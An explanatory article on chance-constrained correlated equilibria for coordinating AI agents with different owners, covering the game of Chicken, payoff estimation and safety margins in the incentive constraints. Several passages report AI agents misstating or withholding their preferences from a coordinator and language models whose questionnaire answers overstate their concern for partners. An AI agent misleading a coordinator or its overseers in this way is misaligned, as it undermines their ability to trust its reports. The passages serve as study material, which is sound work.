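# Chance-constrained correlated equilibria: coordinating AI agents whose objectives are only estimated

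## How a coordinator can make obedience worthwhile

A chance-constrained correlated equilibrium is a method for coordinating self-interested agents when the coordinator has only estimates of their objectives. The coordinator draws a joint plan at random and privately tells each agent its part. Because it cannot force agents to comply, it sets the odds of the draw so that each agent will probably do best by following its recommendation. *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) introduced the method for airports, where a controller limits how many aircraft leave the gates but each airline decides which of its own aircraft go. AI agents that work for different owners pose much the same problem.

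The method builds on the correlated equilibrium, which the mathematician Robert Aumann proposed in 1974 and which takes the agents' interests as known.

### The game of Chicken

In game theory, a game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and their payoffs. Each combination of actions gives every agent a payoff, a number that measures how much that agent wants the outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can raise its payoff by changing only its own choice. The choices may be random, as when an agent takes a risk with probability one third.

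In the game of Chicken, each of two agents can yield or push. For example, two software agents owned by different companies might want the same computing cluster at the same hour. If both yield by holding back part of their work, both do well. If only one yields, the one that pushes does slightly better than if both had yielded, at the other's expense. If both push, the cluster stalls and neither gets anything. The payoffs are as follows, with Agent 1's first.

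| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Agent 1 pushes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent pushes and the other yields, and agents that alternate between these two average 4.5 each. In the third, both agents randomise. If Agent 2 yields with probability q, Agent 1 expects 6q + 2(1 − q) from yielding and 7q from pushing. These are equal at q = 2/3, where both give 14/3, or about 4.67. Because the agents randomise independently, they collide one time in nine.

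Both agents would prefer to always yield and get 6 each. But that is not an equilibrium, because an agent that is sure the other will yield can get 7 by pushing.

### Recommendations in place of orders

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, found that agents can do better than any Nash equilibrium if an outside event links their random choices. One of his examples was a three-by-three game with the payoffs of Chicken in its corners. As Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, retell it, a device selects A, B or C with equal chances. Agent 1 learns only whether A came up, and agent 2 learns only whether C came up. Each pushes if their letter came up and yields otherwise. Neither can gain by acting differently, and each has an expected payoff of 5, more than in any Nash equilibrium of that game.

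Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, put the idea in a form that suits a coordinator. The coordinator assigns a probability to every joint action, meaning one action for each agent, and this probability distribution is called the device. The coordinator draws a joint action from the device and tells each agent only its own action. The agent can then obey by playing the recommended action or deviate by playing another. The device is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating while the others obey. By a theorem that Forges and Ray restate, recommendations alone can achieve any outcome that agents could reach in equilibrium with a richer set of private signals.

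To write the condition down, let z(a) be the probability of joint action a, and uᵢ(a) the payoff of agent i from it. Split a into agent i's own action aᵢ and the actions of all the others, a₋ᵢ. An agent that hears aᵢ learns something about what the others heard. For this agent, the chance that they heard a₋ᵢ is now z(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) divided by the total probability of hearing aᵢ. Weighting the payoffs by these chances gives the deviation gain: what the agent expects to gain by playing some other action bᵢ while all the others obey. Obedience pays when the deviation gain is zero or negative. Multiplying through by the probability of hearing aᵢ removes the division without changing the sign, and leaves the incentive constraint:

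Σ z(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0

The sum runs over every a₋ᵢ, and there is one such constraint for each agent, each recommended action and each alternative to it.

The unknowns in the constraint are the probabilities z. The differences in the square brackets are fixed numbers, so each unknown is multiplied only by a constant, and the constraint is linear in these probabilities. Nash equilibrium constraints are not linear in this way because the agents randomise independently, which makes the probability of a joint action a product of unknowns. The coordinator's goal is usually linear too. For example, the expected total payoff is the sum, over all joint actions a, of z(a) times the total payoff of a.

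The search for the best device is therefore a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, with probabilities that are not negative and add up to one. Standard software solves such problems routinely. This one always has a solution, because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. The practical obstacle is size, since each extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions. *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) sets up the coordinator's task in this way, but it and the other 2026 papers on the method use costs, which agents want to keep low. A payoff is a cost with its sign reversed, and all formulas here are in payoffs.

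### The best device for Chicken

Chicken is small enough to solve by hand. Let m be the probability that the coordinator tells both agents to yield, r₁ that it tells only Agent 1 to push, r₂ that it tells only Agent 2 to push, and c that it tells both to push.

If Agent 1 hears "yield" but pushes instead, it gains 1 when Agent 2 yields (7 rather than 6) and loses 2 when Agent 2 pushes (0 rather than 2). Its incentive constraint is therefore m − 2r₂ ≤ 0, and by symmetry Agent 2's is m − 2r₁ ≤ 0. An agent that hears "push" but yields instead loses 1 when the other agent yields and gains 2 when the other agent pushes, so the constraints are 2c − r₁ ≤ 0 for Agent 1 and 2c − r₂ ≤ 0 for Agent 2.

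The total payoff is 12m + 9(r₁ + r₂). A collision adds nothing to the total and takes probability from outcomes that do, so the coordinator sets c = 0. Adding the two constraints for "yield" and halving gives m ≤ r₁ + r₂, so mutual yielding can have probability at most 1/2. Mutual yielding has a total payoff of 12, compared with 9 when only one agent yields, so the coordinator sets m = 1/2. The constraints then force r₁ and r₂ to be 1/4 each. The total is 10.5, or 5.25 per agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the same device and confirms with a linear program that no correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher total.

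An agent told to push knows that the other will yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by deviating. An agent told to yield knows there is a 2/3 chance that the other will yield too. Obeying then gives 2/3 · 6 + 1/3 · 2 = 14/3 and pushing gives 2/3 · 7 = 14/3, so the agent is indifferent between them.

| Arrangement | Payoff per agent | Deviation gain after "yield" | Deviation gain after "push" |
|---|---|---|---|
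| Alternating between the two pure equilibria | 4.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal chances for the three outcomes without a collision | 5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Best device (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 5.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Both always yield (not an equilibrium) | 6 | +1 | never recommended |

The device with equal chances comes from Aumann's 1987 paper, which uses Chicken with these same payoffs. Each agent's expected payoff is 0.25 lower than under the best device, but an agent told to yield would lose 0.5 by disobeying. A coordinator that wants such a safety margin has to accept lower expected payoffs.

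Forges and Ray give the solution for any game of Chicken in which mutual yielding has the highest total payoff. If t is the extra payoff from pushing against an agent that yields, and s is what an agent saves by yielding to one that pushes, then each of the two outcomes in which only one agent pushes should have probability t / (s + 2t), and mutual yielding should have the rest. Here t is 1 and s is 2, which gives 1/4. When t is larger, the coordinator must tell one agent to push and the other to yield more often, because an agent told to yield obeys only because the other might push.

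### Why the recommendation must be private

That risk deters an agent told to yield from pushing only if the agent cannot tell what the other was told. If the coordinator announced the whole draw to both, half the time they would hear that both should yield, and each agent, expecting the other to yield, would gain 1 by pushing. Agents will follow a public announcement only if it directs them to a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, the Nash equilibrium with the highest combined payoff is the mixed one, at 4.67 each, so keeping the instructions private raises each agent's expected payoff by about 0.58.

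Some games don't need private recommendations. Im and colleagues illustrate correlated equilibrium with two drivers at an intersection, where the coordinator tells one to go and the other to stop, and each driver is equally likely to be the one who goes. Either outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and in their example either gives a higher total payoff than having both drivers stop, so a traffic light that both drivers can see is enough. Privacy is useful when the coordinator wants to include outcomes that are not Nash equilibria, such as both players yielding in Chicken.

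Privacy is also fragile. If two agents can show each other their recommendations before acting, the draw is no longer private, and software agents can exchange messages easily.

### What the coordinator has to assume

Four things have to hold before the agents' obedience follows from the mathematics.

The coordinator must know the payoffs. They are the coefficients of every incentive constraint, and without them it cannot write the linear program down.

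This approach assumes that the agents maximise their expected payoff. *Teaming Up with AI*, a 2026 chapter on coordination and cooperation, recommends modelling AI agents as strategic and rational players, on the ground that the model will fit them better as they improve. That is reasonable, but it depends on how future systems behave. In laboratory experiments, most human subjects follow a coordinator's recommendations, but some do not. The best device also leaves an agent indifferent after recommending "yield", so the agent has no reason either to obey or to deviate.

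Every agent must know the device and trust the coordinator to draw from it. In Chicken, an agent that hears "yield" should obey only if it believes that the other agent will push with probability at least 1/3. If it believes the probability is 30%, it expects to gain 0.1 more by pushing than by yielding. Aumann showed that when agents may hold different beliefs about the odds, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium. He gives an example of a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is always the other's loss, where both agents expect to win 3.

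Finally, the incentive constraint assumes that agents deviate one at a time. It compares obeying with deviating while everyone else obeys, so it doesn't protect against two agents that change their plans together. Forges and Ray list several stricter definitions that rule out profitable deviations by groups. A related weakness is that obedience is not the only equilibrium. If Agent 2 ignores the coordinator and always pushes, Agent 1's best response is to ignore the coordinator too and always yield.

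### Agents with different owners

The scheme is attractive for AI agents because the coordinator enforces nothing, pays nobody and leaves every agent's objective alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that modifying agents' objectives is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes that situation, in which different parties build agents on different language models to optimise different objectives, and the agents must interact without common norms or goals.

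Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, which differ on which side drivers should pull over to for an emergency vehicle. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Hammond and colleagues name a correlation device as one remedy for agents that have had little chance to learn from each other. A coordinator that tells each car where to go would easily solve this case, since both cars have the same goal.

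When agents want different things, the first problem is the assumption that the coordinator knows their payoffs. Im and colleagues call exact knowledge unrealistic even for airlines, whose delay costs are private, differ between companies and change over time. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, study a mediator that knows the rules of the game and its own aims but not what the agents want. They think many modern multi-agent systems are in this situation.

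Asking agents for their objectives does not solve the problem. An agent that acts for someone has to put that person's interests first, as *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes, and those interests can favour misleading others. Someone willing to give ten oranges for an apple may pretend to want it less in order to give only five. Other agents have to keep information private. In a simulated workplace in *Trilemma* (2026), the agents of two data scientists both held out for the same task, each for a private reason. One worried that even admitting to having a reason would reveal too much. In four of 88 runs, the two agents stopped competing and left the decision to a manager, who lacked the private context, and the other task went without a data scientist. A coordinator that relied on what these agents said openly would have inferred the wrong payoffs.

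*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) argues that it is not clear in advance whether AI agents will value other agents only as means to their own goals or care about how the others fare. In Chicken, suppose that Agent 1 adds w times Agent 2's payoff to its own. Under the best device, its gain from deviating after "yield" is then 2/3 · (1 − 4w) − 1/3 · (2 + 7w) = −5w. Agent 1 strictly prefers to obey if it has even slight goodwill towards Agent 2 (positive w), but with even slight rivalry (negative w) it pushes when told to yield as well as when told to push. Agent 2, still obeying, then runs into a collision in a quarter of the draws, and its expected payoff falls from 5.25 to 1.5. A small error in the material payoffs can have the same effect. If pushing past a yielding agent is worth 7.1 to Agent 1 and the coordinator has estimated it at 7, Agent 1 will again push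 every time.

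## Estimating what each agent wants

To write the incentive constraints, the coordinator has to estimate only the payoff differences in their square brackets, which are how much an agent gains or loses by switching from one action to another while the other agents' actions stay the same. Chicken has two of these differences per agent, t = 1 for pushing against an agent that yields and s = 2 for yielding to one that pushes. Larger games have many more, and a game with ten agents and two actions per agent has 5,120 in total.

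### Why differences are enough

Suppose Agent 1's owner collects a bonus of 100 whenever Agent 2 yields. When Agent 2 yields, Agent 1's payoff rises from 6 to 106 for yielding and from 7 to 107 for pushing. Pushing still brings 1 more than yielding, so Agent 1 has no reason to act differently, and an observer could not detect the bonus from its choices. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call two games strategically equivalent if they differ only by such additions, which may depend on the other agents' actions but not on the agent's own. Observers can therefore identify a game from behaviour only up to strategic equivalence.

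For the incentive constraints this is no loss. The bonus cancels in every bracket, so both games have the same correlated equilibria.

Knowing only payoff differences can be a problem when the coordinator chooses among correlated equilibria. If we subtract 5 from each agent's payoff in Chicken whenever the other agent yields, mutual yielding gives each agent 1, and both get 2 if only one pushes. Each agent still gains or loses the same amount by switching actions, but mutual yielding is now worse for the pair than having one agent push, so a coordinator that wants the highest total should never recommend it. A coordinator that has learned only differences can therefore tell which devices the agents would obey, but not which of those devices serves them best. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the coordinator a goal of its own, which it knows from the start.

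### Inferring payoffs from observed play

The easiest information to obtain is a record of what the agents did before the coordinator arrived. Inverse game theory looks for payoffs that would make this behavior rational, usually assuming that the agents were playing a Nash equilibrium.

Sometimes this works well. Suppose the coordinator sees each agent in Chicken yield at random two thirds of the time, and assumes they are playing the mixed equilibrium. Agent 1 must then be indifferent between its actions, so 2/3 · t = 1/3 · s, and s is twice t. The coordinator can't tell from the record whether t is 1 or 10, but the best device depends only on the ratio of s to t.

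If Agent 1 always pushes and Agent 2 always yields, the coordinator learns much less. Agent 1 evidently does not lose by pushing when Agent 2 yields, and Agent 2 does not lose by yielding when Agent 1 pushes. The record doesn't show what Agent 1 would do if Agent 2 pushed. Payoffs of zero for every outcome would fit the record equally well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. The data cannot do that here, even with a longer record of the same play.

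Records of obedience have the same weakness. Under the best device for Chicken, an agent told to yield obeys if s is at least 2t. Years of perfect obedience would show only that this condition holds. The agent could still be exactly indifferent, with s = 2t, and then even a tiny change in its payoffs could make it push.

The equilibrium assumption is doubtful in any case. Zhang and colleagues note that it is unrealistic to expect agents to play Nash equilibria in large games because these equilibria are hard to compute. Yorulmaz and Başar add that agents that keep adapting may not get close to any equilibrium within the relevant period. A coordinator that assumed equilibrium would then attribute behavior to the agents' preferences when it resulted from incomplete learning.

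Passive inference gives a range of possible payoffs. The width of that range depends on which situations the agents happened to encounter, and it may be unbounded.

### Paying agents to reveal their preferences

A coordinator that can pay agents can create the situations it needs to learn what they want. It could hold Agent 2 at "yield" and offer Agent 1 a payment for yielding too. If Agent 1 picks its best action for each round, it will push when the payment is below 1 and yield when it is above 1. The coordinator can find this switching point by binary search, halving the range of possible values with each offer. The payments also provide a unit for measuring Agent 1's preferences, which passive records lack.

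Many software agents instead learn by trial and error, and a common assumption is that they are no-regret learners. An agent's regret after T rounds is the extra payoff it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A no-regret agent may do badly at first, but its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Standard learning algorithms keep total regret below C√T, where C is a constant that depends on the algorithm and the game. With C = 1, total regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, or 0.01 per round.

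Simple binary search fails against these agents because past payments keep influencing their choices. An agent's regret can also be negative, for instance when it has followed changing payments so well that it has done better than any fixed action would have. An agent with regret of −K can play almost anything for about K rounds and still satisfy its regret guarantee, so the coordinator learns nothing from those rounds.

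Zhang and colleagues solved this by treating the payments as moves in a zero-sum game. In the simplest case, there is one agent, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the coordinator sets a payment for every action, between 0 and 2 and averaging 1. The agent wants the sum of payoff and payment to be high, and the coordinator wants it to be low. The coordinator's best choice is to give every action the same sum. If one action had a higher sum than the others, the agent would play it, and the coordinator would do better by moving some of that action's payment to other actions. So in equilibrium, each action's payment is a constant minus its payoff.

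With Agent 2 held at "yield", Agent 1's payoffs in Chicken are 6 for yielding and 7 for pushing. The payments settle at 1.5 for yielding and 0.5 for pushing, so payoff plus payment is 7.5 for either action. The difference between the payments is 1, equal to the difference between the payoffs but in the opposite direction.

The coordinator can approach an equilibrium without knowing any payoffs. After each round, it lowers the payment for each action in proportion to the probability that the agent played it, then adjusts all the payments to fit the limits. This rule is a no-regret algorithm, and when two no-regret players play a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium. The coordinator averages its payments over all rounds and reverses the sign. The agent can respond late to any particular payment because the coordinator uses only the average.

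With several agents, the coordinator studies one at a time. It tells each of the others which action to play and pays 2 for playing it, so obeying is better by at least 1 whatever happens. The agent under study receives a special signal. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents have no regret for each signal separately, so gains from earlier rounds with other signals cannot offset careless play now. The coordinator repeats the procedure for every agent and every combination of the others' actions.

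### How many rounds this takes

Yorulmaz and Başar returned to binary search and made it work against learning agents. Their mediator sees only the outcome of each round, whereas the coordinator in Zhang and colleagues' main model sees the probabilities with which agents choose their actions (though Zhang and colleagues argue that seeing only the actions would change little). The mediator keeps a range that must contain the payoff gap between some action and the agent's best one. It then tests two payments for that action, one at a quarter of the range and one at three quarters.

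Each test runs for a long block of rounds under a new context, a label that marks a separate learning environment for the agent. If the agent plays the action in at least three quarters of the rounds, the payment covers the gap, or nearly does. If it plays the action in at most a quarter of them, the payment is too small. A result in between is inconclusive. The two payments in a pair of tests are half the range apart, so at least one of them is far enough from the true gap to give a clear result. Each pair removes at least a tenth of the range.

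The table gives the number of rounds each method needs to learn all payoff differences to accuracy ε, leaving out constant factors and, in the last row, logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of agents, m is the largest number of actions any agent has, and M is the number of joint actions.

| Setting | Zero-sum payments | Pairs of test payments |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | (m³ + C²m²) / ε² | mC² / ε² |
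| Several agents | (nm³M³ + n⁴m⁴M²C²) / ε² | n³MC² / ε² |
| Several agents, several stages | not covered | n²J / (ρ²ε²) |

In every case, making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this. An agent whose regret may reach C√T can act for T rounds as if its payoffs were off by C/(2√T) and still stay within that regret bound, so an observer cannot distinguish it from an agent that really has those other payoffs. Learning payoffs to accuracy ε therefore takes at least C²/(4ε²) rounds.

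In Chicken, suppose the coordinator wants to estimate every payoff to within 0.05, ignoring the additions that don't matter. Each payoff difference is then accurate to within 0.1, and so is the deviation gain, because it is a weighted average of these differences. In the earlier example, an error of 0.1 was enough to make Agent 1 push every time. Dividing the payoffs by 7 to fit them between 0 and 1 reduces the allowed error from 0.05 to 1/140. With C = 1, no method can guarantee this accuracy in fewer than 4,900 rounds. The proof for the test payments requires 9,216 rounds for each of the first two tests and up to about 181 million for each of the last two.

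These are worst-case guarantees, and real agents may well respond sooner. Software agents that trade computing time every second could perhaps supply enough rounds, but airlines that meet a few times a day could not. Both methods also require the payoffs to stay fixed, and Im and colleagues point out that airlines' delay costs change over time.

The last row of the table is for games in which agents act more than once, such as a negotiation with counter-offers. The coordinator sees only the path that play took, so it learns nothing directly about decisions the agents never reached. Yorulmaz and Başar therefore estimate what an agent expects from each action at a given decision point if everyone follows a prescribed plan elsewhere. They pay the other agents to keep to the plan, and compensate the agent under study whenever one of them departs from it. J is the number of such values to learn,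 which can be enormous, and ρ is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the least accessible decision point. If ρ is 0.1, the bound in the table is a hundred times what it would be if ρ were 1. Errors also add up across decision points. If each value is accurate to within ε, the estimated gain from a deviation can be off by 2ε times the number of the agent's decision points.

The guarantees depend on how the agents learn. The coordinator has to know C to decide how long a test should last, and if the agent learns more slowly than C implies, the stated accuracy is wrong. The method with test payments also needs the agent to start afresh in every new context, and Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing this condition as an open problem. Their experiments used simulated learning algorithms playing Stag Hunt and a small version of poker. A language model that begins each round with an empty memory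 would not learn from past payments, although it might respond to a payment described in its instructions.

Zhang and colleagues show that the smallest total payment needed to learn what agents want grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so even a coordinator that hoped to pay nobody would need a budget for at least this stage. Because some error always remains in the estimates, their scheme then pays agents at least 2ε extra to obey.

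### Asking language models to choose

Researchers can study language models more directly by asking them to make thousands of choices between stated outcomes. The usual analysis assigns each outcome a utility and assumes that the probability of choosing one outcome over another rises with the difference between their utilities, so again only the differences matter.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, estimated utilities for seven models from their pairwise choices in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. Each domain had between 136 and 168 outcomes, and the models saw every sampled pair in both orders. They set aside 5% of the pairs and fitted utilities to the choices in the rest. The utilities predicted choices in the held-out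 pairs with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and no model fell below 0.889 in any domain. The models also almost always preferred to save more members of a given group rather than fewer.

Good predictions of this kind show that the ranking is right, but a coordinator also needs to know how strong the preferences are, because the incentive constraints depend on their strength. A coordinator who knows that Agent 1 prefers to push when its opponent yields and to yield when its opponent pushes can tell that the game is Chicken, but not whether s is at least 2t.

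The strength of a model's preferences is less stable than their order. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. For models with public weights, they could measure the strength of a preference without repeating the question, from the gap between the internal scores that the model uses to compute the probability of answering "A" or "B". All twelve models were averse to risk, though to different degrees, and they ranked portfolios consistently. But moving an option to another position on the list could change its score, and adding a third option that was plainly worse than the others could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Such shifts can reverse a choice when an agent is close to indifferent, as an agent that hears "yield" is under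 the best device for Chicken.

### When stated preferences do not guide behaviour

Even a stable preference is useful to a coordinator only if the agent acts on it. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by offering the same outcomes as rewards. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece was selected as the best. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking for one version of each piece, and from the bottom third for the other. Three other language models, which were not told about the rewards, judged which version was better.

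The pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

When the prompt urged the models to make an effort, their pieces won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Offering to fund a harmful cause lowered the win rate to 40.5% against a prompt that mentioned no cause. So the models could write better or worse, the judges could detect the difference, and the models were not indifferent to every consequence. But they did not work harder for the outcomes they had said they preferred.

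This result is a reason to be cautious about filling in a coordinator's incentive constraints from a questionnaire. But the coordinator's situation is somewhat different. Zhou and Ackerman measured effort on a task, whereas an agent in Chicken chooses between two actions with known consequences, which is closer to the original questionnaire. They also left out the newest frontier models because of the cost.

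Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) play three games: a public goods game, a game in which players contribute to avert a shared loss, and a game about a shared resource that can run out. Each game had 500 versions, lasting one to five rounds, and the model played with a scripted partner whose rule it knew. The models also answered 15 sets of questions designed to measure concern for oneself, for others, for equality and for the environment.

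When given no instructions about what to value, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in their answers to the questions, but almost none in the games. In the final rounds, where there was no future to plan for, every model also earned more for itself in every game than its answers predicted. A coordinator that relied on the answers would have greatly overestimated how much the models cared about their partners' payoffs.

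### Separating preferences from mistakes

To estimate preferences from play, Abels and colleagues had to account for agents sometimes choosing badly. A small contribution to a public good may come from selfishness, short-sighted planning or inconsistency. They therefore fitted two sets of parameters together, one for what the agent values and one for how it decides. The second set covers how reliably the agent picks the better action, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, whether it tends to repeat its actions, and how often it moves at random.

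An agent's mistakes can help the coordinator identify its payoffs. If Agent 1 always pushed when it knew Agent 2 would yield, and never pushed when it knew Agent 2 would push, the coordinator would learn only that t and s are positive. Suppose instead that it pushes 73% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. The log-odds of pushing are then about 1 and −2. If log-odds are proportional to the payoff difference, as in Abels and colleagues' model of choice, s is twice t. The overall scale remains unknown, since large payoffs with unreliable choices would produce the same behavior as small payoffs with reliable ones. Abels and colleagues fix the scale by making the weights on different goals add up to one.

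However, the result depends on what kind of mistakes the coordinator assumes the agent makes. If the coordinator believes that the agent makes one move in ten at random, the same percentages imply that s is about 2.19 times t. It would then tell both agents to yield 52% of the time instead of 50%. If the agent actually makes no random moves, s is only twice t, and an agent told to yield gains about 0.06 by pushing, so it has reason to disobey even though the coordinator's data are accurate. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the preference and decision-making parameters together does not uniquely separate the two.

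Their estimates nevertheless carried over from one game to another. The researchers gave the models 23 different sets of priorities, fitted the parameters in one game, and used them to predict choices in another. The predictions were generally at least as accurate as those from a benchmark that used the intended priorities and assumed optimal play. For environmental and material goals, estimates from another game also matched an agent's behaviour better than its answers to the questions did. If a coordinator cannot observe agents in the game it wants to manage, observing them in a similar game is a better substitute than giving them a questionnaire.

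An operator's description of its agent is not a safe substitute either. When Abels and colleagues instructed models to care only about the environment, the average weight they inferred for it was 0.985 in the game about averting a loss but 0.423 in the game about a shared resource. The tests were short games against partners with known rules and used only one wording of each instruction.

### What the coordinator should record

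For each agent, the coordinator needs its best estimate of the payoff differences and a measure of how wrong that estimate may be. This measure is σ, the standard deviation of the estimation error, which is the difference between the agent's true deviation gain and the coordinator's estimate of it. Each agent should have its own σ, since the coordinator may have observed some agents for much longer than others.

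Learning by payments gives an outer limit on the error in the coordinator's estimate, which holds if the agent learns as fast as the coordinator assumed. A statistical fit like that of Abels and colleagues gives a range of plausible values, which is right if its model of how agents choose is right. Neither gives a standard deviation that the coordinator can put directly into its constraints, so it also has to choose a probability model of the error. Some agents may also have distorted what the coordinator learned about them.

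An error size is valid only for the conditions under which it was measured, so the coordinator should record the game, the partners, the wording of the instructions and the model version. Any of these can change without the coordinator's knowledge. Buchanan and Foster retrained an open model to chosen levels of risk aversion and came close to those levels. An agent's operator could do the same overnight, and the coordinator's estimate would then be out of date.

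## Adding a safety margin to the incentive constraints

The simplest way for a coordinator to use estimated payoffs is to treat them as exact and compute the best correlated equilibrium, called the nominal device. For Chicken with the estimates t = 1 and s = 2, the nominal device has probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

### Why the nominal device is fragile

Under this device, an agent that hears "yield" has an estimated deviation gain of exactly zero. If the coordinator's error is as likely to be positive as negative, the true deviation gain is above zero half the time, and the agent then does better by pushing. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the error, so reducing σ from 1 to 0.001 still leaves it at one half.

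Most games have the same problem. If every incentive constraint had some slack, the coordinator could usually improve the device by moving a little more probability to the outcomes it likes best, so the best device tends to satisfy at least one constraint with equality. The exception is a game in which the coordinator's favourite outcomes are already Nash equilibria that the agents would lose by leaving, as in the example of two drivers at an intersection from Im and colleagues. A driver told to go would lose 2 by stopping, and one told to stop would lose 4 by going, so both would still obey if the error in these losses were smaller than 2.

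In Chicken, even tiny errors can greatly reduce the agents' average payoff. Suppose that the two agents' errors are independent and far too small to affect an agent told to push, and that each agent expects the other to obey. A quarter of the time both errors are negative, both agents obey, and each expects 5.25. Half the time exactly one agent has a positive error and always pushes. It still gets about 5.25, but the other agent gets only 1.5. In the remaining quarter both agents always push and get nothing. The average is 3 per agent, well below the 4.67 they could get by randomising without a coordinator.

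Other linear programs have the same problem. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied 90 programs from a standard test collection. According to MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, changing the uncertain data by 0.01% was enough to make the best solution severely violate the constraints in 13 of them. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also computed solutions that tolerate such errors and found them almost as good as the originals.

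### From a probability to a margin

A coordinator can protect a device in the same way, by adding a margin to the incentive constraints. In their February 2026 paper on airports, Im and colleagues proposed the chance-constrained correlated equilibrium (CC-CE), which requires each incentive constraint to hold with a probability the coordinator chooses. They analysed its properties in a second paper in March.

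The derivation starts with one agent deviating from one recommended action to one alternative. Let g be the coordinator's estimate of the agent's gain from this deviation. The true gain is g + η, where η is the estimation error. In the March paper, Im and colleagues assume that η is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each agent has its own σ and a single η, which shifts all its deviation gains by the same amount.

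Obedience pays when g + η ≤ 0. The coordinator picks a confidence level α and requires

P(g + η ≤ 0) ≥ α

The coordinator controls g through its choice of device, but it cannot control η. The probability on the left is the chance that η is no greater than −g. For a normal error this is Φ(−g/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The requirement Φ(−g/σ) ≥ α is the same as −g/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(α), where Φ⁻¹(α) is the α-quantile, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability α. Rearranging gives

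g + κ ≤ 0, with κ = σ · Φ⁻¹(α)

The constraint no longer contains a probability. It is the ordinary requirement that the estimated deviation gain is not positive, tightened by a safety margin κ. The quantile is 0 at a confidence level of 50%, 1.28 at 90%, 1.64 at 95% and 2.33 at 99%. With σ = 0.5, the coordinator must estimate that an agent would lose at least 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 by deviating before it can be 90% confident that the agent will obey.

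Other error distributions lead to other margins. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) allows any distribution and uses its α-quantile as κ.

At a confidence level of 50%, κ is zero and the CC-CE is an ordinary correlated equilibrium of the estimated game, so a coordinator that uses the nominal device implicitly accepts that level. Below 50%, κ is negative, which permits recommendations that the coordinator expects agents to disobey. In Chicken with σ = 1, a confidence level of 15% would allow the coordinator to tell both agents to yield every time, although each would probably push.

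### Weighting the margin

The estimate g depends on conditional chances, so the coordinator again has to multiply through by the probability of hearing the recommendation to get a linear constraint. This multiplies κ as well:

Σ z(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + κᵢ] ≤ 0

The payoffs u are now the coordinator's estimates, and κᵢ is the margin for agent i. Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026) write the constraint in this form in *Scaling Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibrium Computation for Exclusive Resource-Assignment Games*. Their earlier papers write it with conditional probabilities and call it linear, though it is strictly linear only after the multiplication.

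The margin κ belongs inside the sum, where it is weighted by how often the coordinator recommends the action. If κ were added once, outside the sum, an action recommended in one draw out of ten would need a margin of 10κ. For an action that is never recommended, the constraint would become κ ≤ 0, which is false for any positive margin. In Chicken, adding a margin of 0.5 outside the sum would leave only one device, which has the agents take turns pushing and gives them 4.5 each. With the correct weighting, they can get 5 each.

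Each square bracket is still a fixed number with κᵢ inside it, so the program remains linear as long as the coordinator's goal is linear. It also has the same unknowns and number of constraints as before. A coordinator that already has software for correlated equilibria only needs to add κᵢ to the payoff differences.

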